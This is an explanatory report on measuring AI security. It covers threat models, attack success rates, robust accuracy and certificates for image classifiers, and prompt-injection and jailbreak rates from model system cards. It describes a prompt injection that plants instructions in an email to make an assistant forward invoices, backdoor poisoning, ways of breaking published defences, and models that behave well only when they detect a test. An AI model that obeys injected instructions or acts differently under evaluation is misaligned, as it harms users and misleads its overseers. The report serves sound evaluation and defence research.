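# Security metrics for AI systems: measuring goal alignment, adversarial robustness and the interpretability-accuracy trade-off

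## What it means to measure the security of an AI system

The *security* of an AI system is its ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it do otherwise. Security metrics are numbers that help people judge that ability. These systems include classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories; language models, which produce text; and agents, which are models with tools for acting on the world, such as a web browser or a mail account. Developers, buyers and regulators also want to know whether a system pursues the goals they intend, and whether anyone can look inside and check.

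Nobody has settled how to measure the security of an AI system. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the programme of a research meeting in April 2026, lists frameworks and concepts for measuring AI security among the topics still to examine. That same week, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* on a gathering of security practitioners where even the meaning of such a measurement was an open question.

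### An email assistant and four of its properties

Take an assistant that runs on a language model and has access to one person's email. It reads incoming messages, drafts replies, and files or forwards mail on request.

Suppose a stranger sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, its security has failed. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, an attacker redirects an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the same case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST.

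An AI system can also fail when nobody has tampered with it. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to keep the inbox under control, and the assistant might start archiving unanswered messages because it has come to pursue an empty inbox. This is a failure of *goal alignment*, the degree to which what a system pursues matches what its developers or users want it to pursue.

*Adversarial robustness* is how well performance or good behaviour holds up under inputs that an attacker chooses. It is only part of security. The assistant's security also depends on whether someone can steal the user's password or tamper with the model's training data, and testing with malicious emails cannot show whether either is possible.

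Finally, the user may want to know why the assistant marked one message as urgent and ignored another. An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow directly, without a second method to explain them afterwards. A mail filter made of ten written rules is interpretable. The assistant is a *black-box model*, meaning a person can't follow its workings because they are too complex or its owner keeps them secret.

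A good score on one of these properties is poor evidence about another. The assistant that archives unanswered mail may be extremely robust, in that it keeps archiving no matter what anyone sends it. The ten-rule filter is easy to read and probably easy to fool. An assistant with no bad goal may still obey a malicious email. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) accordingly has separate headings for defining a system's purpose, for checking that the system works as specified and for resilience against adversaries.

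Even so, a tester can't always keep them separate. Deciding whether an attack on the assistant worked requires knowing what the assistant should have done, which is a question about alignment. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Some robustness benchmarks count it as a security failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text. But some developers never trained their models to refuse such requests, so those models will reproduce the text without being attacked. Their poor scores reflect a design choice and have little to do with their robustness.

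### Threat models

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants the invoices and knows which model the assistant runs on and which defences surround it. The stranger can send fifty emails but can't log in to the account or alter the model.

Suppose a vendor advertises an assistant that "resists 98% of attacks". Testers usually express this as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as reached within a stated number of attempts. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The vendor's ASR is 2%, but we can't interpret it without knowing how many attempts it covers and where the attacks came from. If 2% is the chance that a single attack email works, and attempts are independent, an attacker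 who can send fifty emails has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the testers took their emails from an old public list, the 2% applies only to attackers who use such lists.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. A vendor can dismiss every successful attack as unfair, while a critic can "break" any model by imagining an attacker who rewrites its parameters.

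Once the threat model is on the table, the claim can become exact. Take an image classifier $f$, and let the attacker replace an image $x$ with any image $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer departs from the true label $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,L(f(x), y)\,]$$

A robustness test is after the average of the *worst* loss the attacker can cause:

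$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

The only important new symbol is the max, and it causes most of the difficulty. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate an average. Testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it with the best attack they have. If that attack falls short of the worst case, the system looks more robust than it is.

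Carlini and colleagues base how much the attacker should know on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and let security rest at most on a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, sets a lower minimum, under which the attacker should know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

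A threat model also limits what a good result covers. Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack as a break if it uses a class of changes the defence never claimed to withstand. This is a fair rule for scoring research papers, but attacks outside the threat model can still harm users. For example, an attacker could steal a user's invoices through an image attachment if the vendor had tested only text.

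### The metric, the concept and the decision

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 200 malicious emails and six of the attacks succeed. The metric is the attack success rate (ASR), which is 3%. This stands for a broader concept, the assistant's security against instructions that determined attackers inject into a real inbox. The decision is whether a company should connect the assistant to its payroll mailbox.

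Each step from one to the next needs an argument. The step from metric to concept depends on *measurement validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. (The later comparison of jailbreak success rates makes this step more exact by using an estimand, the quantity in the world that a number should estimate.) The step from concept to decision must also account for the stakes. An ASR of 3% may be tolerable for a system that handles a mailbox full of newsletters but unacceptable for one that handles payroll.

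Computer security has long struggled with the validity of its metrics. NIST (2010) warned that simple counts, such as the number of viruses that antivirus software detects, are especially hard to interpret. A rise in that count might mean more attacks or a better scanner. In *Bad security metrics*, Flater (2018) treated it as generally acknowledged that few security metrics predict as well as their uses require. In slides for a NIST workshop, he argued that five kilograms means five times a standard unit, but that in most cases it would be nonsense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another, because vulnerability has no such unit and a count of known flaws does not provide one.

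Many security metrics already exist. According to *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026), one survey of software security found 346 metrics in 63 papers, while Verendel's critical survey of 90 quantitative security models and metrics concluded that the validity of such approaches remains largely unclear.

Getting from a metric to the concept it is meant to measure is even harder for AI. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that capability, interpretability and risk can't be read directly off an instrument, so researchers fall back on narrow metrics for particular tasks. Sometimes a metric measures a different concept altogether. Gary McGraw, a cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), told Goldman that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks rather than how secure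 the systems themselves are. A model can be excellent at finding vulnerabilities in other people's software and still be insecure itself. (The discussion of composite scores returns to the institute's paper, announced in BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026).)

Even a valid metric tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. If the vendor adjusts the assistant until all 200 test emails fail, the ASR drops to zero, but an attacker's new email may work as well as before. Something similar seems to have happened in research on image classifiers. Over a decade, later tests showed that most new heuristic defences were flawed, which Schwinn and colleagues blame on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. Often the attack that exposed a defence's flaws already existed when its inventors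 published it.

### Why security is harder to measure than performance

An ordinary performance test draws cases at random from the kind the system will handle in use. Rare failures count for little in such a test because users will rarely run into them. An attacker, however, chooses cases deliberately. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger it.

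Random testing also rarely finds such failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three billion inputs, whereas an attacker who understands the system may need only one to make it fail.

So testers search for failures on purpose, but a search that finds none does not show that none exist. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that watching a system fail can show that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security concerns what will not happen at any time in the future. Herley reports using a six-letter, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not show whether the password was secure.

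Failed attacks still provide some evidence of security. Herley's argument applies to claims with no time limit, such as "no attacker will ever get in", which cannot be tested. The claim that a skilled attacker will not get in within forty hours can be tested, at least for that attacker. Carlini and colleagues, who call robustness a "negative goal", likewise allow some confidence in a defence after people who know how it works have tried hard to defeat it and failed; how much depends on how hard they tried.

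This suggests measuring effort, which people have done for decades. At a 1996 conference on computer assurance, according to the *Conference Report*, Tomas Olafson of Chalmers University presented an experiment in which students tried to breach a system. The times to a breach seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under an exponential distribution with a known mean, a system that has gone eight hours without a breach is as likely to be breached in the next hour as it was in the first. Not everyone accepts effort as a measure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence which stretches an attack from one second to ten has not increased robustness. This is surely right for seconds, but a defence that stretched an attack to ten weeks might send the attacker elsewhere.

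Security measurements can go out of date. If the provider updates the model or the user connects a calendar, last month's ASR was measured on a different system. Attackers also change their methods, and even a mathematical proof may not hold against new attacks. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, describes how Murray and co-authors formally proved that information in the seL4 operating-system kernel flows only where its security policy permits. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a leak through the processor itself, which violated the verified property. Vassilev and colleagues find a similar pattern in machine learning, where new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries a type of attack that their inventors did not foresee.

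### When the system reacts to the test

In a security test, the party that adapts is an attacker outside the system, but in a test of goal alignment it may be the system itself. The email assistant was trained on a great deal of text and might recognise a staged inbox. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, a spotless record is evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that models are already learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use. Staged tests of misconduct must account for this *evaluation awareness*.

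A tester also can't establish that an AI system is secure just by asking it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts that AI systems will help produce evidence about security, for example by writing tests. But it argues that a system's own claim that its output is safe isn't sufficient assurance, and that someone else must be able to check it.

### Inspection, and what it might cost

Because tests can miss rare failures and a system may behave differently under observation, inspecting the system itself would be a useful second source of evidence. Suppose someone has tampered with the assistant's training so that a certain phrase makes it leak mail. A thousand test emails without the phrase would not reveal the leak. Vassilev and colleagues note that such poisoning can persist through safety training and that attackers can trigger it on demand. In an ordinary program, a reviewer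 might find the line of code responsible. A model's behaviour is determined by learned numbers called weights, and Vassilev and colleagues doubt that organisations can audit these for vulnerabilities in the way they often audit open-source software.

An interpretable model, meaning one that people can follow, would let the reviewer examine how it works. An attacker could examine it too, but a threat model that follows Kerckhoffs' principle already assumes this. The usual worry is that requiring a model to be interpretable lowers its predictive performance.

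For a given task, dataset and performance measure, such as accuracy on new cases, let $a$ be the accuracy of the best model of any kind and $a_I$ the accuracy of the best model that a person can follow. The accuracy lost by requiring interpretability is $a - a_I$. This gap can be zero, but it can't be negative, because the models of any kind include the interpretable ones. Researchers can compare only the models they managed to train, not the best possible ones, so the gap they measure can be positive or negative and depends on how much work went into each model.

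Adding an explanation to a black-box model afterwards avoids the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because it doesn't change the model or its accuracy. But the reviewer is then reading an explanation that may not match what the model does.

This report begins with image classifiers, because their threat model can be written as one inequality and many of their defences have been broken. It then turns to language models, where the attacker writes free text. Testers measure the attacker's effort in attempts, hours or dollars, so two success rates may not be comparable. The report treats proofs separately because they can cover attacks nobody has tried. The discussion of goal alignment covers formal measures of the goals a system pursues and staged tests of its behaviour. To examine the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, the report compares interpretable and black-box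 models directly on tabular data, then considers the harder case of text. Composite scores and legal requirements follow, because they turn this evidence into a decision.

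## Robust accuracy of image classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a classifier receives each image as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A digital photograph usually stores 256 levels of each colour, so one level is a step of 1/255 on this scale.

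Under the usual threat model for this dataset, the attacker can change each of the 3,072 values independently by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and succeeds if it outputs any wrong class. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. In symbols, the attacker adds a list of changes $\delta$ to the image $x$, subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any value.

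*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst change the threat model allows. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the classifier $f$ is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if $f$ is right for every allowed $\delta$. Since $\delta = 0$ is allowed, robust accuracy can't exceed *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on unmodified images.

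Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes for comparison an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can try every allowed $\delta$. Even if an attacker changes values only by whole colour levels, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 options, which gives up to 17^3072 combinations, a number with about 3,780 digits. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method stays fast as the network grows.

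Testers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A common attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the image's 3,072 values would push the classifier towards a mistake. PGD moves every value a little in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from its original, and repeats.

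PGD can miss a change that would fool the classifier, so the share of images that survive it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out. A better attack can lower the measured share without changing the true robust accuracy.

The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be loose. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a classifier trained by a fast method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. PGD had missed successful attacks on about one test image in eleven. For other classifiers, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found a difference of only about one percentage point with 40 steps of PGD, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment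 Studies*. Because the difference varies, no standard correction can convert a weak attack's score into a strong one's.

Some defences make matters worse by disabling the attack without removing the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values coarsely before classification. A tiny change to a value then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by another method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked seven published defences that had problems of this general kind. According to Schwinn and colleagues, a few principles were enough to break most defences of the period. Attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defence added randomness, and replaced any step that had no usable gradient with a smooth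 approximation when computing the direction of attack.

Schwinn and colleagues also describe two checks that can expose a faulty test. An attack with more computing time should do at least as well as the same attack with less. And if the tester removes the limit of 8/255, accuracy should collapse, because the attacker can replace the cat with a picture of a truck. If accuracy stays high even then, the attack software isn't working properly against that classifier, and the score under the normal limit is very weak evidence of robustness.

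### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Letting each inventor of a defense choose the attack was a poor way to test defenses, so Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a common test. It combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and has no settings that a tester must tune. Some of the attacks use the gradient and some only query the classifier, so a classifier can't pass just by hiding its gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

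RobustBench ranks classifiers by this test. A fixed set of attacks can't suit every defence. The alternative is an *adaptive attack*, which an expert designs for one particular defence. The leaderboard's maintainers consider adaptive attacks valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. They therefore exclude classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying, since such defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder. They also accept results from adaptive attacks run by outsiders, and publish the lowest figure anyone has obtained as the "best known" robust accuracy.

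The difference between the two figures is most instructive where someone has added a new component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse, for example, is an addition that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Another defence adds a block based on a differential equation (a "neural ODE"). The leaderboard has figures for the networks with and without the addition:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
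|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet, a 2023 network | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A 2021 network trained with extra data | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same network with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

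Each addition raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but under attacks tailored to the addition, each modified network scores lower than the one it was built on. Testers attacked MeanSparse with the smooth-approximation method described above, and the neural ODE with altered images that had fooled the original network. These results remove the evidence that the additions helped, but they don't prove that the additions did harm, since the original networks may not have faced equally tailored attacks.

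The leaderboard also includes three methods from 2019 and 2020, two of them published at major conferences, that have clean accuracy around 90% but robust accuracy below 0.3%.

### The best scores, and what a perfect score would mean

In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. For roughly one test image in four, an attacker can cause a mistake with changes of 8/255 or less. An influential 2018 method scored 44.04% on the same measure of robust accuracy.

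In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report slightly better accuracy for a different type of network, at 95.76% clean and 74.97% under AutoAttack. These scores are self-reported, and the April leaderboard does not include them. Given what happened to MeanSparse, self-reported scores this close to the top deserve some caution. The leaderboard is also ageing. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel found in July 2026 that the leaderboard's most recent classifier dated from 2024.

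Nearly all the high scores come from *adversarial training*. At each step, the developer attacks the training images and adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. They also trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images.

They then trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted a formula to the results to predict the effect of further scaling. It predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset. Even approaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network used a little over 10^21 operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude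 is uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone won't solve the problem soon.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people also classify around 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly. In about one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, one altered photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants.

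Robust accuracy is a valid measure only if the correct label stays the same for every image within 8/255 of the original. Where the label changes, the test counts a classifier's answer as wrong even when it matches people's. A robust accuracy of 73.71% is therefore better compared with about 90% than with 100%. The 90% is a rough estimate, however, and the attacked images came from one particular network.

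It is less settled why ordinary networks score zero. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They consider all the images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and measure the set's dimension, the number of independent directions in which these images vary. Natural photographs of one class vary in around 10 or 20 directions, while the images an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space, so a small change to any photograph of a dog can produce an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had confident sets of lower dimension. This is a correlation, and the causal argument relies on a simplified model in which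 the sets are ellipsoids. Still, the explanation gives a reason to expect that a network can't have high robust accuracy while confidently classifying vast numbers of images that no person would recognise.

### Certificates from random noise

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a *certificate* helps establish a lower bound by proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter the classifier's answer. One RobustBench entry has both bounds, with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The top entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack, but no proven minimum.

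As Schwinn and colleagues note, most certification methods either fail to scale to large datasets or need a lot of extra computation. Cohen and co-authors presented one of the more scalable methods, *randomized smoothing*, in 2019. It treats the original classifier as a box that takes an image and returns a class:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every copy.
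2. Classify each noisy copy, and let the most common class be the answer.
3. Estimate $p$, the probability that a noisy copy gets this winning class. To be safe, use a lower confidence limit for $p$.

The answer then can't change for any alteration of the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the mean. The length of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

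The formula comes from the case where the original classifier has a flat boundary, with the winning class on one side and something else on the other. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies lands on the winning side, the image must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the boundary. Moving the image towards the boundary moves the copies with it. When the image reaches the boundary, half of the copies lie on each side and the vote is tied. A real classifier's boundary is not flat, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other shape with the same $p$ loses its majority after a smaller shift, so the radius holds for every classifier.

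With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64.

It would be easy to read 0.64 as far more than 8/255, which is 0.031. But the two numbers measure different things. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes an alteration of Euclidean length

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74$$

This is well over twice the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover the first threat model. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate only covers changes of up to just under 3/255. But it does cover an attacker who changes a single value by 0.6, or 153 colour levels, which the first threat model forbids, so neither guarantee includes the other.

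Certifying a larger radius requires either a higher $p$ or more noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 1.74 requires $p$ to be about 0.99975. Even if the classifier gave every noisy copy the same label, the tester would need about 27,000 copies of each image to establish this with 99.9% confidence, compared with 66 copies for $p = 0.9$. If $p$ stayed at 0.9, the same radius would require a $\sigma$ of about 1.36, which is more than the range from black to full brightness, and few classifiers could recognise anything through that much noise.

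The certificate also covers only the voting procedure as a whole. If a developer certifies the vote but deploys the original classifier alone to save time, the guarantee does not apply.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The most robust classifiers make more mistakes on untouched images than the best ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that this can be unavoidable. Their argument uses a constructed problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, equally common. Each example has one strong feature and many faint ones:

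- The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of the $d$ faint features is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

A single faint feature says almost nothing about the label, but together they say a great deal. With 3,072 of them and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.054, a classifier that adds them up and takes the sign is right 99.87% of the time. Now let an attacker change every feature by up to $2\eta$. If a classifier's clean error rate is at most $e$, then

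$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

For $p = 0.95$ and 99% clean accuracy, $e$ is 0.01 and robust accuracy is at most 19 × 0.01 = 19%.

The proof is short. The attacker leaves the strong feature alone and shifts each faint feature by $2\eta$, so that the faint features now point to the wrong label. In 95% of attacked examples, the strong feature is then right and the faint ones are wrong. But exactly the same mixture occurs without any attacker, in the 5% of examples with the opposite label whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart. Whatever answer makes it right on the attacked example makes it wrong on the clean one. The attacked case is 19 times as common, so each percentage point of clean error can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. (In the remaining attacked examples, the exchange is even less favourable.)

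A classifier that ignores the faint features and uses only the strong one has a clean accuracy of 95%. Its robust accuracy is also 95%, because a change of $2\eta$ is too small to flip the strong feature. In this problem, lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the upper bound on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

The theorem is correct, but like the impossibility results for language-model filters discussed later, it applies only under its assumptions, which photographs need not satisfy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) argues that real images from different classes differ by more than twice the largest change the attacker can make. Suppose that any two photographs of different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one value. Then no image can be within 8/255 of two photographs from different classes. A classifier could therefore label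 every image within 8/255 of a photograph with that photograph's class, and have perfect clean and robust accuracy on those photographs. This is impossible in the constructed problem because the noise makes the two classes overlap.

Yang and co-authors' reply shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, at least on the photographs in the dataset. It doesn't show that training can find such a classifier, or that the classifier would work on new photographs. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues adds a further complication. If people no longer see a horse in some of the attacked horse photographs, their boundary for "horse" passes within 8/255 of those photographs, even though no photograph of another class is nearby.

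Training results give the reply some support. Wu and colleagues used a training method with a setting, $\beta$, that controls the weight given to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points. Raising it further, to 6, lowered both. More data, by contrast, improved both. A network trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under PGD. When synthetic images made up 90% of the training mix, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. A fixed trade-off would not allow both to rise by about 17 points, so much of the apparent conflict must come from having too little data.

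In practice, robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones, because papers on robustness rarely report the ordinary classifier's accuracy. For 41 CIFAR-10 classifiers in this threat model, he found a published figure for an ordinary classifier with exactly the same architecture. The robust versions were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The average loss was 8.52 points across 30 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs where the limit is 4/255, and 13.96 points across ten classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

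These averages include many old classifiers, and the ordinary scores come from papers and model collections with different training recipes. The choice of comparison matters as well. The top entry on RobustBench is 1.1 points below the leaderboard's own ordinary network but 5.8 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data, which scores 99.50%. A company choosing between products would care about the second figure; a researcher asking what adversarial training does to a given network would want an ordinary network of the same design, trained on the same data. (None of this concerns the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model, which is a separate comparison.)

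### Attacks outside the pixel limit

An attacker has no reason to keep pixel changes within the limit of 8/255. People would barely notice a photograph shifted one pixel to the left, but the shift can turn a black pixel beside a sharp edge white, a change of about 32 times the limit. The attacker could also cover part of the object or photograph it from an odd angle. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy within the limit might still fail on any of these images.

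Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They note that the vast majority of research has nevertheless focused on it, and much less on unrestricted attacks.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports wider tests of 36 image models, using six kinds of change that include masks placed over the picture, altered objects, image corruptions and shifts in artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average. But this broader testing is less thorough for each kind of change, because some of the tests, such as random perturbations, do not search for the worst case.

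Rando and colleagues defend research on the narrow problem because everyone can agree on what counts as an attack and whether it worked. With language models, researchers almost always let the attacker write any text, and whether an attack has succeeded is a matter of judgement.

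## Attempts, hours and dollars needed to break a language model's safeguards

Testers measure how much effort an attacker needs to break a language model's safeguards, in attempts, hours of expert work or dollars. They can't define the worst case, let alone compute it, because there is no limit on what an attacker may write.

Researchers apply these measures to prompt injection and jailbreaks. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. The safeguards include the model's training to refuse and separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is *universal* if it works across many requests.

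### Success by number of attempts

Developers often publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The firm collected attacks from an online arena where thousands of people try to break AI agents, and kept those that worked against several models. It found that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within one attempt 4.7% of the time, within 10 attempts 33.6% of the time, and within 100 attempts 63.0% of the time.

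Press accounts disagree about which test produced these numbers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to Gray Swan's benchmark, while VentureBeat attributes them to coding environments. They cannot come from coding, because the success rates the card reports there are far lower. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting, coding attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

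How should success grow with the number of attempts? The earlier calculation for a stranger with fifty emails generalises. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 4.7\%$, the formula overshoots:

| Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
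| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose a benchmark has two scenarios, and an attempt succeeds 10% of the time in the first and never in the second. The average is 5% per attempt, and from that the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost certainly break only the first scenario, so the actual success rate would be about 50%.

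A mixture of this kind fits the Opus 4.5 results closely. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Three numbers can't establish this pattern, and attempts may also depend on each other, for instance because later attacks resemble earlier ones that failed. But if something like it is true, the 63% average describes almost no user's actual risk, because some users would be safe from these attacks however often the attacker tried, and the rest would almost certainly be hit within 100 attempts.

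Nor is the formula a ceiling in general. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independent attempts would.

### The same model in different settings

An agent's vulnerability depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

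Those last two percentages look more precise than they are. They match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, so a single scenario moves the result by about seven percentage points. The small number of scenarios probably also explains why, in the Opus 4.5 card, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 does slightly worse on computer use with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), a difference of one scenario in 14.

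In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. This makes the concentration of failures visible. The following figures are for models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts that succeed | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken | Opus 5: attempts that succeed | Opus 5: scenarios broken |
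|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

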